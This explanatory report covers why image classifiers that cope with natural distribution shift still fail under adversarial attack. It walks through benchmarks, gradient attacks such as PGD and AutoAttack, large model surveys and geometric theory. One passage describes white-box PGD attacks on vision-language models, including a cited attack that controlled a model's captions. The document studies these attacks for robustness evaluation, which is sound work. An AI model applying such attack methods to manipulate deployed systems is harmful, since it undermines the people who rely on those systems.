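# Why image classifiers that cope with natural variation still fail under targeted attack

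## Two ways to test an image classifier

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and chooses a name for what it shows from a fixed list. Most modern classifiers are deep neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic operations with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers train a network by running it on labelled pictures and making small changes to the weights until its outputs match the labels. They then report its clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test images it labels correctly.

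Clean accuracy measures how well a classifier labels pictures much like its training pictures, while robustness concerns what happens to the label when the picture changes but the object in it does not. Researchers test robustness in two ways. They can collect or simulate changes that occur in ordinary photography, such as fog, blur or an odd viewpoint, and count the errors. Or they can search, separately for each image, for a small change that makes the model being tested wrong. A network can do well on the first kind of test and still get every image wrong on the second.

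### From pixels to a label

The network receives a colour photograph as a list of numbers, three for each pixel, running from 0 to 255 or, after rescaling, from 0 to 1. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes, has 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) describes how the network turns these numbers into a label. Each layer transforms the output of earlier layers, and the last layer produces one score per class, called a logit. The softmax formula then turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the total, so that the results are positive and add up to one. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 for "cat", "dog" and "ship" become probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%, and the network labels the picture "cat".

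Geometrically, every possible CIFAR-10 image is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions, and the classifier divides that space into regions with different labels. The surface where the label changes is the decision boundary.

Training needs a measure of how wrong an answer is, called the loss. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class: about 0.4 in the example if the picture shows a cat, and 2.4 if it shows a ship. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each adjustable number, showing how fast the loss rises as that number increases slightly. Developers use the slopes for the weights to adjust them and reduce the loss, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and uses the slopes for the pixels. One backward pass through the network gives all 3,072 pixel slopes, and their signs show whether to raise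 or lower each colour value to increase the loss. These slopes are reliable only close to the image at which the attacker computed them.

### Natural variation and its test sets

Natural variation covers changes in an image that nobody chose in order to cause an error. When test images differ systematically from the training images, researchers speak of a distribution shift. *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally-Robust Models* (2022) separates natural shifts, which consist of new and unaltered images, from artificial ones, in which software modifies existing images. The usual test sets are variations on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs whose standard version has 1,000 classes:

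- **ImageNet-C.** Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, applied 15 simulated corruptions, among them noise, motion blur, snow and JPEG compression, at five strengths each.
- **ImageNet-V2.** Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, repeated the original collection procedure as closely as they could and gathered 10,000 new photographs.
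- **ImageNet-R.** Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, assembled 30,000 paintings, toys, embroideries and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes.
- **ImageNet-A.** This set holds 7,500 unaltered images from 200 classes that, according to *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024), are naturally hard for ImageNet models.
- **ObjectNet.** Here people photographed household objects in their own homes, varying the pose, background and camera angle on purpose.

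Classifiers cope with some kinds of natural variation better than others. Models lost 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNet-V2, and the best one that Recht and colleagues tested fell from 83% to 72%. Part of that drop may come from how the new images were selected. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a later estimate that correcting for statistical biases in the selection reduces the drop to 3.6%. Accuracy falls much further on renditions. ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer network, mislabelled 7.9% of ordinary photographs from the 200 classes and 63.9% of the renditions.

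ImageNet-A does not fit neatly on the list. Its photographs are natural, but according to *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023), an algorithm selected the ones that a ResNet-50 most often misclassifies. A score on ImageNet-A therefore does not measure average accuracy on ordinary photographs.

### Average error and worst-case error

Write *f* for the classifier, *x* for an image, *y* for its correct label, and V for a set of permitted variations. The expression 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, and E stands for an average. The two tests then measure:

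Average-case error = E over images ( E over random *v* from V ( 1[ *f*(*v*(*x*)) ≠ *y* ] ) )

Worst-case error = E over images ( maximum over *v* in V ( 1[ *f*(*v*(*x*)) ≠ *y* ] ) )

Both formulas average over images, but inside that average the first draws a variation at random and the second takes the most damaging one. Hendrycks and Dietterich make the same contrast, though their worst-case formula, read literally, uses a single perturbation for all images. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) uses the worst perturbation for each image separately, which is the field's convention.

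Suppose that each image has 1,000 equally likely variants and a model fails on exactly one of them. The model labels a random variant correctly 999 times in 1,000, so its average accuracy is 99.9%. But every image has a variant that fails, so its worst-case accuracy is 0%. A second model is right on all variants of 999 images in every 1,000 and wrong on all variants of the remaining image. Its average and worst-case accuracy are both 99.9%, so average accuracy alone doesn't distinguish the two models. Random testing is also slow to find the first model's failures. A tester who tries 100 different variants of each image will find the failure for only one image in ten.

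Real networks can behave much like the first model. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) trained a small network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with pixel values between 0 and 1. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused no errors on the images they tried, and noise of 0.3 caused errors on 4.3%. Changes they computed specifically for that network, averaging only 0.065 in size, caused errors on all the images.

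### Norms, budgets and threat models

Worst-case error means little until the set V is fixed, because an attacker with no limits could paste in a picture of something else. Researchers usually let the attacker add a perturbation δ, a list of changes to the image's colour values, and cap its size, measured by a norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

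The cap on the size of a perturbation is called the perturbation budget, ε. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of robust models, uses an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet, so each colour value may move by at most 8 or 4 of its 255 steps. Its ℓ2 budget on CIFAR-10 is 0.5. The two norms allow different changes to an image. Moving all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by the full 8/255 gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget. But an attacker with the ℓ2 budget could move a single colour value by half its range, far more than the ℓ∞ budget allows.

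Researchers choose these budgets so that the correct label should be the same for every permitted input. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has chosen or altered by search so that the model misclassifies it, although people still see the right answer. The norm is only a rough proxy for human perception, and Modas (2022) points out in *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* that what counts as perceptible is subjective. Croce and colleagues call robustness to small perturbations necessary but not sufficient.

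A threat model specifies what the attacker knows, what they may change, and by how much. RobustBench assumes a white-box attacker, who has complete access to the model, including its weights. A black-box attacker lacks that access and must rely on the model's outputs or on a substitute, called a surrogate model. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model labels correctly under *every* perturbation the threat model allows, so a robust accuracy figure means little without its threat model.

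### Searching for the worst case

Attacks on learning systems are older than deep learning. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) points to work on spam filters from 2004 and 2005. The search that researchers now use on images appeared in recognisable form in Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which was first published in 2013 and went online four years later. They described an attacker by goal, knowledge and capability. Their attack followed the gradient of the classifier's score and moved the input back to the edge of the permitted region whenever it strayed too far from the original. It made a simple linear classifier label a handwritten "3" as a "7", even though the altered digit only weakly resembled a 7.

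Also in 2013, Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change that would give an image a chosen wrong label, and coined the term "adversarial examples". They made barely visible changes to a varied set of photographs that led AlexNet, a leading network of the time, to label every one an ostrich. Their search was slow, but *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced a fast method. It changes every pixel by the maximum allowed amount in a single step, in the direction given by the sign of the loss gradient for that pixel.

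Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps instead. Mądry and colleagues made it the standard attack, and also used it inside adversarial training, which trains a network on altered images. One round goes as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss for the current image.
2. Move each colour value by a fixed step in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Project: pull back any value that has left the budget or the valid range of colours.

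A picture with two grey pixels illustrates the method. Both pixels start at 100, the budget is 8 grey levels and the step is 4. Let *a* and *b* be the changes to the two pixels, and suppose the correct class leads the only other class by 60 − 6*a* + *b*(2 − *a*). The label flips when the lead falls below zero. The loss rises as the lead falls, so the attacker moves each pixel against the slope of the lead.

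| Step | Slopes of the lead | Move | Pixels after projection | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 100, 100 | 60 |
| 1 | −6, +2 | +4, −4 | 104, 96 | 44 |
| 2 | −2, −2 | +4, +4 | 108, 100 | 12 |
| 3 | −6, −6 | +4, +4 | 108, 104 | −12 |

In the third step the first pixel would have reached 112, but the projection pulls it back to 108. The second pixel first goes down and then up, because its slope changes sign once the first pixel has moved. The single-step method cannot make that correction and would jump straight to 108 and 92, where the lead is again 60. A tester who stopped there would count the image as safe.

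Real networks also score lower against stronger attacks. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues measured one of their adversarially trained networks at 87.3% accuracy on clean images, 56.1% against the single-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty. They started each search from a random point within the budget, since different starting points can lead to different results.

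### What a measured robust accuracy is worth

All three measurements used the same network, and only the attack improved. A successful attack on an image proves that a damaging perturbation exists, but after a failed attack, there may be no such perturbation or the search may have missed it. Robust accuracy measured by attack is therefore an upper limit on the true value. Croce and colleagues note that computing the true value is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, which means that no efficient general method is known.

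Gradient searches can also fail to find adversarial examples that exist. Biggio and colleagues had already found that neural networks appeared more robust than other classifiers in their tests on malicious PDF files, because the gradient was close to zero in many places and the search stalled. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) shows how easily this can happen with cross-entropy loss. Multiplying all of a network's logits by a large constant leaves every label unchanged, but the probability of the chosen class rounds to one and the gradient rounds to zero. One network tested in the paper kept 89.48% accuracy under a PGD attack that used cross-entropy, but 0.00% when the attack used a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the logits.

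Croce and Hein's remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks that need no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that shorten their steps when progress stalls, one with cross-entropy and one with the scale-free loss. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that crosses the decision boundary, and the fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes without using gradients. An image counts as broken if any of the four succeeds. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models with no random component. For all but one, they got a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 the difference exceeded ten percentage points.

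RobustBench adopted AutoAttack as its standard test. *VanillaBench* (2026) still describes RobustBench as the most widely used benchmark of its kind, but faults it for leaving out ordinary, undefended models as a baseline. RobustBench excludes some designs that defeat gradient searches without becoming much more robust, such as models with random components, but AutoAttack can still overestimate the robustness of models that qualify. One had a published robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack reduced that to 18.5%, and it fell to 7.4% when Croce and colleagues reran Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, from 30 random starts. They now flag any model on which Square Attack clearly improves on the gradient attacks, and ask for an adaptive attack, which is designed for the specific defence. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) cites a newer attack that beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models.

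A lower limit on robust accuracy requires a certificate, a proof that no perturbation within the budget changes the label of a given image. For one MNIST network, Croce and Hein report a proven lower limit of 93.32% and an upper limit of 93.96% from AutoAttack, so the true value lies within a range of less than one percentage point. The two limits are usually further apart, and for networks not trained for certification, the proven limit is often far below the measured one.

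## Surveys of many models and how the two kinds of robustness relate

Researchers can run both kinds of test on any classifier to check whether models that cope well with natural variation also resist attack. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) made the first large-scale comparison in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. They tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions, for a total of about a billion predictions. The models included 78 ordinary ones, 86 intended to be more robust, and 30 trained on far more data than the standard ImageNet training set.

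The conditions included natural shifts, such as ImageNet-V2, ObjectNet, ImageNet-A and two sets of video frames, and artificial ones, such as 38 kinds of corruption and several PGD attacks. The attack budgets were small, at most 2/255 in the ℓ∞ norm.

### Separating robustness from accuracy

A more accurate model usually scores higher on shifted images too, even if it isn't especially robust. Taori and colleagues illustrate this with two models. The first scores 80% on the standard test set and 75% on a shifted one, and the second scores 90% and 76%. The second model is one point better on the shifted images, but its accuracy drops by 14 points, compared with 5 for the first.

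They therefore defined effective robustness as accuracy on shifted images beyond what a model's clean accuracy predicts:

ρ(*f*) = acc₂(*f*) − β(acc₁(*f*))

Here acc₁ is clean accuracy, acc₂ is accuracy on the shifted images, and β is the trend among ordinary models, found by fitting a straight line to their accuracies after converting each accuracy *p* to ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. A model on that line has a ρ of zero.

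Suppose the trend predicts 70% accuracy on the shifted images for a model with 80% clean accuracy, and 80% for one with 90% clean accuracy. Then the first model in the example has a ρ of +5 points and the second has a ρ of −4.

A high ρ can still belong to a poor model, because a treatment might lower both accuracies and lower the clean one more. So there is a second measure, relative robustness, which compares a treated model *f*′ with the model *f* it came from:

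τ(*f*′) = acc₂(*f*′) − acc₂(*f*)

If the first model was made by treating an ordinary model that scored 87% on clean images and 77% on shifted ones, its τ would be −2 points. The treatment would have moved the model above the trend line but lowered its accuracy on both test sets. A useful treatment needs both ρ and τ to be positive.

### What predicts accuracy under natural shift

Clean accuracy predicted accuracy on new photographs very well. Among ordinary models, the trend line accounted for practically all the variation in accuracy on ImageNet-V2 (r² = 1.00) and 95% of it on ObjectNet. A better architecture raised both scores but left the model on the line. Most robustness treatments also failed to lift models clearly above it.

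The main exception was extra training data. A network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes had a ρ of 2.1 points on ImageNet-V2, and several trained on a billion Instagram images reached 1.5. These gains are small for the amount of data involved. EfficientNet-L2, which learned partly from 300 million extra images, lost 7.5 points on ImageNet-V2 instead of the 8.6 predicted by the trend. Another network trained on the same 300 million images had a ρ of −0.23. Extra data sometimes helped much more on the renditions in ImageNet-R, where ρ reached 29.1 points.

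Taori and colleagues also tested the effect of dataset size by training models on subsets of ImageNet. They cut the number of images per class by factors of up to 32 and, separately, reduced the number of classes to 500, 250 and 125. Smaller training sets lowered accuracy, but the models stayed on the trend line. Either the variety of the larger collections matters more than their size, or the benefit begins only at some size above ImageNet's 1.2 million images.

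ImageNet-A behaved differently from the other sets of photographs because its images were selected for being misclassified by one model, ResNet-50. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on it. Among more accurate models, each extra percentage point of clean accuracy came with at least eight more points on ImageNet-A.

### Does resistance to attack carry over?

Among the models with robustness treatments or extra data, resistance to PGD attacks was almost no help in predicting how a model would cope with a new set of photographs. Its correlation with effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 was −0.05. The correlation for resistance to simulated corruptions was a little higher, at 0.24.

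Video was a partial exception. For each video, the testers chose one frame and its neighbours within a window of about twenty frames, which people would see as nearly identical. They then scored the model on whichever frame it handled worst. This is a worst-case test like those in the previous section, except that the permitted variations are a small set of real frames, so the tester can try them all.

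Adversarially trained models did better here than their clean accuracy predicted, with an average ρ of 6.7 points on the first video set and 4.9 on the second. That makes sense, since adversarial training trains a network to give the same answer to slightly different images. But these models had also lost accuracy on ordinary images. For the ResNet-50 networks, average τ was −8.5 points on the first set and −0.7 on the second. They changed their answers less from frame to frame, but a ResNet-50 without adversarial training still got more of the worst frames right. EfficientNet-L2 had a ρ of 2.4 points on the first set and 7.4 on the second while keeping its high accuracy.

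Adversarial training did bring a net gain on some renditions. One adversarially trained network had a ρ of 22.7 points and a τ of +5.7 on ImageNet-R. The effect of adversarial training on natural robustness therefore depends on the kind of variation. Training against small perturbations can help with near-duplicate frames and drawings but do nothing for a new set of ordinary photographs.

### Larger models and more data

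Models have improved a great deal on natural shifts since 2020. *DINOv3* (2025) describes a network with seven billion weights that learned from images without labels. With a simple linear classifier trained on top, the network scores 88.4% on ImageNet, 81.4% on ImageNet-V2, 91.1% on ImageNet-R, 86.9% on ImageNet-A and 79.0% on ObjectNet. It mislabels about 9% of the renditions in ImageNet-R, compared with 64% for ResNet-50. Its 7.0-point drop on ImageNet-V2 is only slightly smaller than EfficientNet-L2's. None of these tests involves a search for a damaging perturbation.

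Ordinary photo editing still affects large pretrained models. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, tested six models from two families: CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images with captions, and DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3. They applied nine common edits, such as JPEG compression and brightness changes, and measured how far each edit moved the model's embedding, the list of numbers it uses to represent an image. Embeddings of the same picture were often far apart, and a blur that imitates frosted glass cut the accuracy of one ImageNet classifier by 9.4%. Among CLIP models of similar size, transformers, which divide an image into patches and relate them to one another, were steadier than convolutional networks such as ResNet, which scan the image with small filters.

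In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. They measured the attack success rate, which is the share of images a model labels correctly at first but gets wrong after the images are altered. On average, training on ten times more data was associated with a success rate 3.2 percentage points lower, and making the model ten times larger was associated with a rate 13.4 points lower.

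The six categories of "attack" were random colour changes, two kinds of geometric mask, manipulations with objects from another image collection, the corruptions of ImageNet-C and the renditions of ImageNet-R. None used gradients or searched for a perturbation suited to the particular model, so in this report's terms they mostly test average error under visible changes. Zimmerli and colleagues leave the question of whether the trends hold for gradient attacks to future work.

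The estimated effect of data also shrinks once model size is taken into account. Developers usually train larger models on more images, and in this sample the two sizes had a correlation of 0.59. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both at once, the effect of ten times more data fell to 0.46 points, while the effect of a model ten times larger stayed at 12.5. Going from 1.2 million to 22 billion images would lower the attack success rate by about 13 points on the first estimate and by 2 on the second. Curation may matter more than volume. Attacks succeeded least often against the largest DINOv2 model, at 10.3%, which was trained on 142 million selected images. Two models trained on about 155 times as many images came close to that rate but did not match it.

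### Both scores for the same model

Surveys often report the two kinds of robustness for different models. *EasyRobust* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives AutoAttack results for adversarially trained ImageNet models, the best of which scores 75.05% on clean images and 47.42% under attack at a budget of 4/255. It gives results on natural shifts for an entirely separate set of models.

Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, measured both kinds of robustness for 326 models. Their attack score is the geometric mean of the shares of clean accuracy that a model keeps under the single-step gradient attack and under ten-step PGD, both at 8/255. Their out-of-domain score is the share it keeps on five other image sets: renditions, sketches, photographs with altered textures, edge drawings and silhouettes. None of the five consists of new photographs of ordinary scenes, so the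 score covers only part of natural variation, along with some artificial changes.

The table shows both scores for several models. SigLIP2, MetaCLIP and CLIP are vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text and label a picture by comparing it with the class names.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Share kept on out-of-domain images | Share kept under gradient attack |
|---|---|---|---|
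| SigLIP2-L/16 | 82% | 106% | 32% |
| MetaCLIP-L/14 | 79% | 107% | 9% |
| CLIP-L/14, trained on two billion images | 75% | 107% | 1% |
| DINOv2-B, with a linear classifier | 85% | 79% | 12% |
| ResNet-50 | 76% | 50% | 3% |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 64% | 41% | 36% |

A share can exceed 100% because some out-of-domain sets are easier in other respects. ImageNet-R, for example, has far fewer classes than the standard test. The CLIP model in the third row does better on drawings and silhouettes than on ordinary photographs, but a gradient attack cuts its accuracy to about a hundredth of what it was. Adversarial training raised ResNet-50's attack score twelvefold but lowered its out-of-domain score.

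SigLIP2 appears to be an intermediate case. It had the highest out-of-domain accuracy of all 326 models, 87%, and kept 32% of its clean accuracy under attack. But the attack was fairly weak, and when Hesse and colleagues used AutoAttack instead, nearly all models without adversarial training fell below 10%. A group of ResNets and similar networks trained with an unusually long recipe dropped from 47% to 5%. The vision-language models they examined averaged 1%, so SigLIP2's 32% probably overstates its resistance. AutoAttack was apparently also run at a smaller budget, since adversarially trained models scored higher on it than on the original attacks.

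Across all 326 models, the rank correlation between the attack score and the out-of-domain score was −0.08, too small to distinguish from zero (p = 0.15). This agrees with the result of Taori and colleagues five years earlier, although the image sets, models and measures differed.

Some of the survey's comparisons are more tightly controlled. Hesse and colleagues matched 24 vision-language models with supervised models built on corresponding image networks. The vision-language models had a higher average out-of-domain score (1.00 versus 0.56) but a lower AutoAttack score (0.01 versus 0.09). The researchers also compared 16 transformers trained on standard ImageNet with versions trained on a larger ImageNet collection. More data raised the out-of-domain score from 0.61 to 0.69 and lowered the AutoAttack score from 0.09 to 0.05, though the statistical evidence for both changes is modest (p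 < 0.1). In 11 pairs of ordinary and adversarially trained models, adversarial training raised the AutoAttack score from 0.04 to 0.68 but the out-of-domain score only from 0.60 to 0.63.

Evidence on models that answer questions about pictures is more limited. Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, ran white-box PGD on two of them with 500 image-question pairs. At a budget of 8/255, accuracy fell from 87.4% to 79.0% for LLaVA-1.5-13B and from 42.8% to 33.0% for Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision. These drops are smaller than those of the classifiers, but the attack probably missed the worst perturbations. Llama's accuracy rose to 36.2% when the budget doubled to 16/255, whereas worst-case accuracy cannot rise with the budget, because a larger budget permits every perturbation that a smaller one does. Llama's clean score was also far below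 the 75.2% that Meta reports, which Fox and colleagues attribute mainly to their set-up. They cite a 2023 attack by Schlarmann and Hein that controlled the captions of a similar model, OpenFlamingo, with a budget of only 1/255.

### Correlations and causes

The surveys include many models that cope with natural variation but fail under attack, so the first kind of robustness does not guarantee the second. They are much less informative about why. SigLIP2 and ResNet-50 differ in architecture, size, training data, training objective and how they assign labels, and comparing their scores cannot separate the effects of these differences.

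Both the size and direction of a correlation can depend on which models a survey includes. Hesse and colleagues found that convolutional networks with higher attack scores tended to have lower out-of-domain scores, while transformers showed the opposite pattern. The negative relation also disappeared for convolutional networks trained on the larger ImageNet collection. When they restricted the sample to models like those in an earlier study by Chang Liu and colleagues, which had reported a positive relation, they obtained a correlation of 0.69. The full-sample correlation of −0.08 combines these groups that behave differently.

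A correlation near zero is also hard to interpret when one of the scores hardly varies. Under AutoAttack, models in the survey scored 0.04 on average with a standard deviation of 0.03, leaving out the highest and lowest tenth. When nearly every model fails, their ranking contains little information, and a real link between the two kinds of robustness could go unnoticed. The safer conclusion is that the methods that have improved natural robustness so far have not added much resistance to attack.

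A test can predict robustness without being a useful way to train for it. Taori and colleagues found that a model's accuracy on blurred or brightened images predicted its accuracy on new photographs better than most other artificial tests did, but models trained on such images did not gain substantial effective robustness on those photographs. Comparing matched pairs of models reduces the problem of inferring causes from correlations but does not remove it. The 24 vision-language models had learned from captions and from far more images than their partners, and they had 275 million weights on average, compared with 152 million. Any of these differences, or several together, could account for their higher scores on drawings and sketches.

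## Mathematical results on how rare errors can lie close to most images

Surveys of existing models cannot isolate causes, so researchers turn to mathematical analysis. They take a classifier or a collection of images that is simple enough to analyse completely, and calculate how far a typical image lies from the nearest error. It is still unclear how much of the result carries over to photographs.

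### A linear classifier

The simplest classifier multiplies each colour value by a weight and adds up the products. The sign of the total, called the score, decides between two labels. Suppose an attacker may change each of the *d* colour values by at most ε and wants to lower the score. The best plan is to lower every value that has a positive weight and raise every value that has a negative one. Each change then lowers the score by ε times the size of its weight, and all of them together lower it by

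ε (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|) = ε‖w‖₁

where ‖w‖₁, the ℓ1 norm, is the sum of the sizes of the weights. If a coin toss decides the direction of each change instead, most of the changes cancel. The typical size of a sum of random terms is the square root of the sum of their squares, so the score moves by only about ε‖w‖₂.

When all the weights have the same size *a*, the aligned change has an effect of ε*da* and the random change has an effect of ε*a*√*d*, so their ratio is √*d*. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for ImageNet models, has 150,528 colour values, so the aligned change is about 388 times as effective as the random one.

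Suppose each weight is +0.01 or −0.01 and the image has a score of 3. Moving every colour value by one of its 255 steps, each in the direction that lowers the score, reduces the score by 5.9 and flips the label. Moving every value one step in a random direction typically changes the score by about 0.015. Random moves would have to be 197 steps each to typically change the score by 3.

The ratio between the effects of the two changes is largest, at √*d*, when all the weights are equal. It falls to 1 for a classifier that uses a single colour value, and lies between 1 and √*d* for all other weights. How easily an image can be attacked also depends on the size of its score, which is a sum of 150,528 products. If typical scores grew in proportion to *d*, larger images would be no easier to attack.

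Goodfellow and colleagues used this argument in 2014 to explain adversarial examples, proposing that deep networks are close to linear over short distances. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) instead attributes them to the high dimension of the set of images that a network assigns to one concept. It cites an objection by Tanay and Griffin, who argued that linearity isn't a sufficient explanation and that the decision boundary must also tilt so that it passes close to the images in directions along which images hardly vary.

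### From errors in noise to the nearest error

In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) found a way to check how well the linear picture fits real networks. They added Gaussian noise to images, shifting each colour value by a random amount from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and asked what a model's error rate on the noisy copies implies about the distance from the original image to the nearest error.

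Suppose the decision boundary near an image *x* is flat and lies at a distance *r*. Gaussian noise spreads equally in all directions, so a noisy copy crosses the boundary exactly when the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary exceeds *r*. That part is a single random number with standard deviation σ. Write Φ(*t*) for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *t*. If the model errs on a share μ of the noisy copies, then

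μ = 1 − Φ(*r*/σ), and therefore *r* = σΦ⁻¹(1 − μ).

With μ = 1%, the nearest error is 2.33σ away. A typical noisy copy lies σ√*d* from the original, or 388σ for the 224 by 224 image, so the nearest error is more than 160 times closer than a typical noisy copy.

Rare errors can lie much closer to an image than its typical noisy copies do, but only in high dimensions. Ford and colleagues give the example of noise with standard deviation σ = 0.1 and an error rate under that noise of μ = 1%, which puts the nearest error at a distance of 0.23. A typical noisy copy is 0.17 away in three dimensions, closer than the error, but 5.54 away in the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10.

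The distance to the boundary grows slowly as errors become rarer. If the model errs on one noisy copy in a million, the boundary is 4.75σ away, and at one in a billion it is 6σ away.

A flat boundary is also the most favourable shape. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality states that, of all regions containing a given share of the noisy copies, the half-space beyond a flat boundary has the fewest copies within any given distance of it. A region with bumps or separate islands has more copies near it. So if *any* model errs on a share μ of the noisy copies, with μ below one half, at least half of all the noisy copies lie within σΦ⁻¹(1 − μ) of an error.

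That guarantee covers the noisy copies but not the clean image *x*. In principle, a model could make all its errors outside a ball centred on *x*. If 1% of the noisy copies fell outside the ball, a typical copy would be about 1.6σ from an error, but *x* would be nearly 390σ from one. The formula is exact for the clean image only when the boundary is flat, so researchers have to measure how well it fits.

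Ford and colleagues tested the flat-boundary prediction on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. Some had ordinary training, some were trained on noisy images, and one was adversarially trained. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the model erred 1% of the time and used PGD to search for the nearest error. Most of the distances were close to the prediction. The adversarially trained network deviated most, with errors further away than predicted.

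The formula can be far off for a single image. An ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of one panda picture "miniature poodle", and from that rate the formula predicts that the nearest poodle error is at a distance of 0.246. The attack found one at 0.189. When any wrong label counted, it found an error at 0.024, about a tenth of the distance predicted for the poodle error.

Ford and colleagues concluded that errors on noisy images and adversarial examples arise from the same phenomenon. Random noise occasionally moves an image into the region where the network makes errors, and an attack moves it there by the shortest route. Their training experiments partly support this. Adversarial training made the CIFAR-10 network more accurate on noisy images, and training on noise made networks somewhat harder to attack. Several published defences that had already failed against better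 attacks also failed to improve accuracy on noisy images.

However, errors in noise are hard to remove. A CIFAR-10 network trained on noisy images correctly labelled 99.9% of them, but only 77.5% of new noisy images. The link between errors in noise and vulnerability to small perturbations also has exceptions. An adversarially trained MNIST network resisted small perturbations without becoming more accurate in noise, which Ford and colleagues attribute to a decision boundary that is far from flat.

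The argument applies to Gaussian noise, not to natural variation in general. Adversarial training lowered accuracy under the most severe loss of contrast from 85.7% to 55.3%, and it also lowered accuracy in fog. New photographs, drawings and fog are not random steps in all directions from a known image, so no formula relates the error rate on them to the distance of the nearest error. The near-zero correlations in the surveys are therefore compatible with a close link between the error rate under noise and that distance. Randomized smoothing, a method for certifying classifiers, uses this link by taking a vote over noisy copies of an image.

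### When nearly every point is close to an error

Several theorems from 2018 start from a whole distribution of images instead of noise around one image. They rely on concentration of measure, which means that in many high-dimensional spaces, nearly every point is close to any region that isn't too small.

A sphere of radius 1 in *n* dimensions is the standard example. The squares of a point's *n* coordinates add up to one, so a typical coordinate is about 1/√*n* in size, or 0.045 in 500 dimensions. Almost the whole surface therefore lies in a thin band around the equator, whichever point is chosen as the north pole. A polar cap that covers 1% of the surface extends down to a height of 2.33/√*n* above the equator, or about 0.10 in 500 dimensions, so most points on the sphere are only about 0.10 away from it. Any other region with the same area is, on average, at least as close.

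*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) studies classifiers that tell whether a point in *n* dimensions came from a sphere of radius 1 or a surrounding sphere of radius 1.3. If a model of any kind errs on a share μ of the inner sphere, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most about Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√*n*.

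"Adversarial Spheres" describes a network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points from two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions. It made no errors on 20 million new points, but a version of PGD that stayed on the sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18. The closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. With an error rate of one in ten million, the average distance could be at most about 0.23, so the network was not unusually fragile for its accuracy.

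A simpler network showed how such rare errors arise. Its decision boundary was an ellipsoid with 500 adjustable coefficients, and it was free of errors only if every coefficient lay within a certain range. After training on a million points, more than half of the coefficients were outside that range, yet it made no errors on 20 million test points. The deviations average out on a random point, but an attacker can move along the few directions in which they don't. With unlimited training data, the same network learned a perfect boundary and had no adversarial examples.

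Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, proved a general version of the sphere result that holds for any space with concentration of measure and any classifier with some fixed error rate, such as 1%. The proof first shows that at least half of the space lies a short distance from the errors, then that nearly all of the space lies a short distance from that half. When an image consists of *n* independent parts, an attacker needs to change only on the order of √*n* of them.

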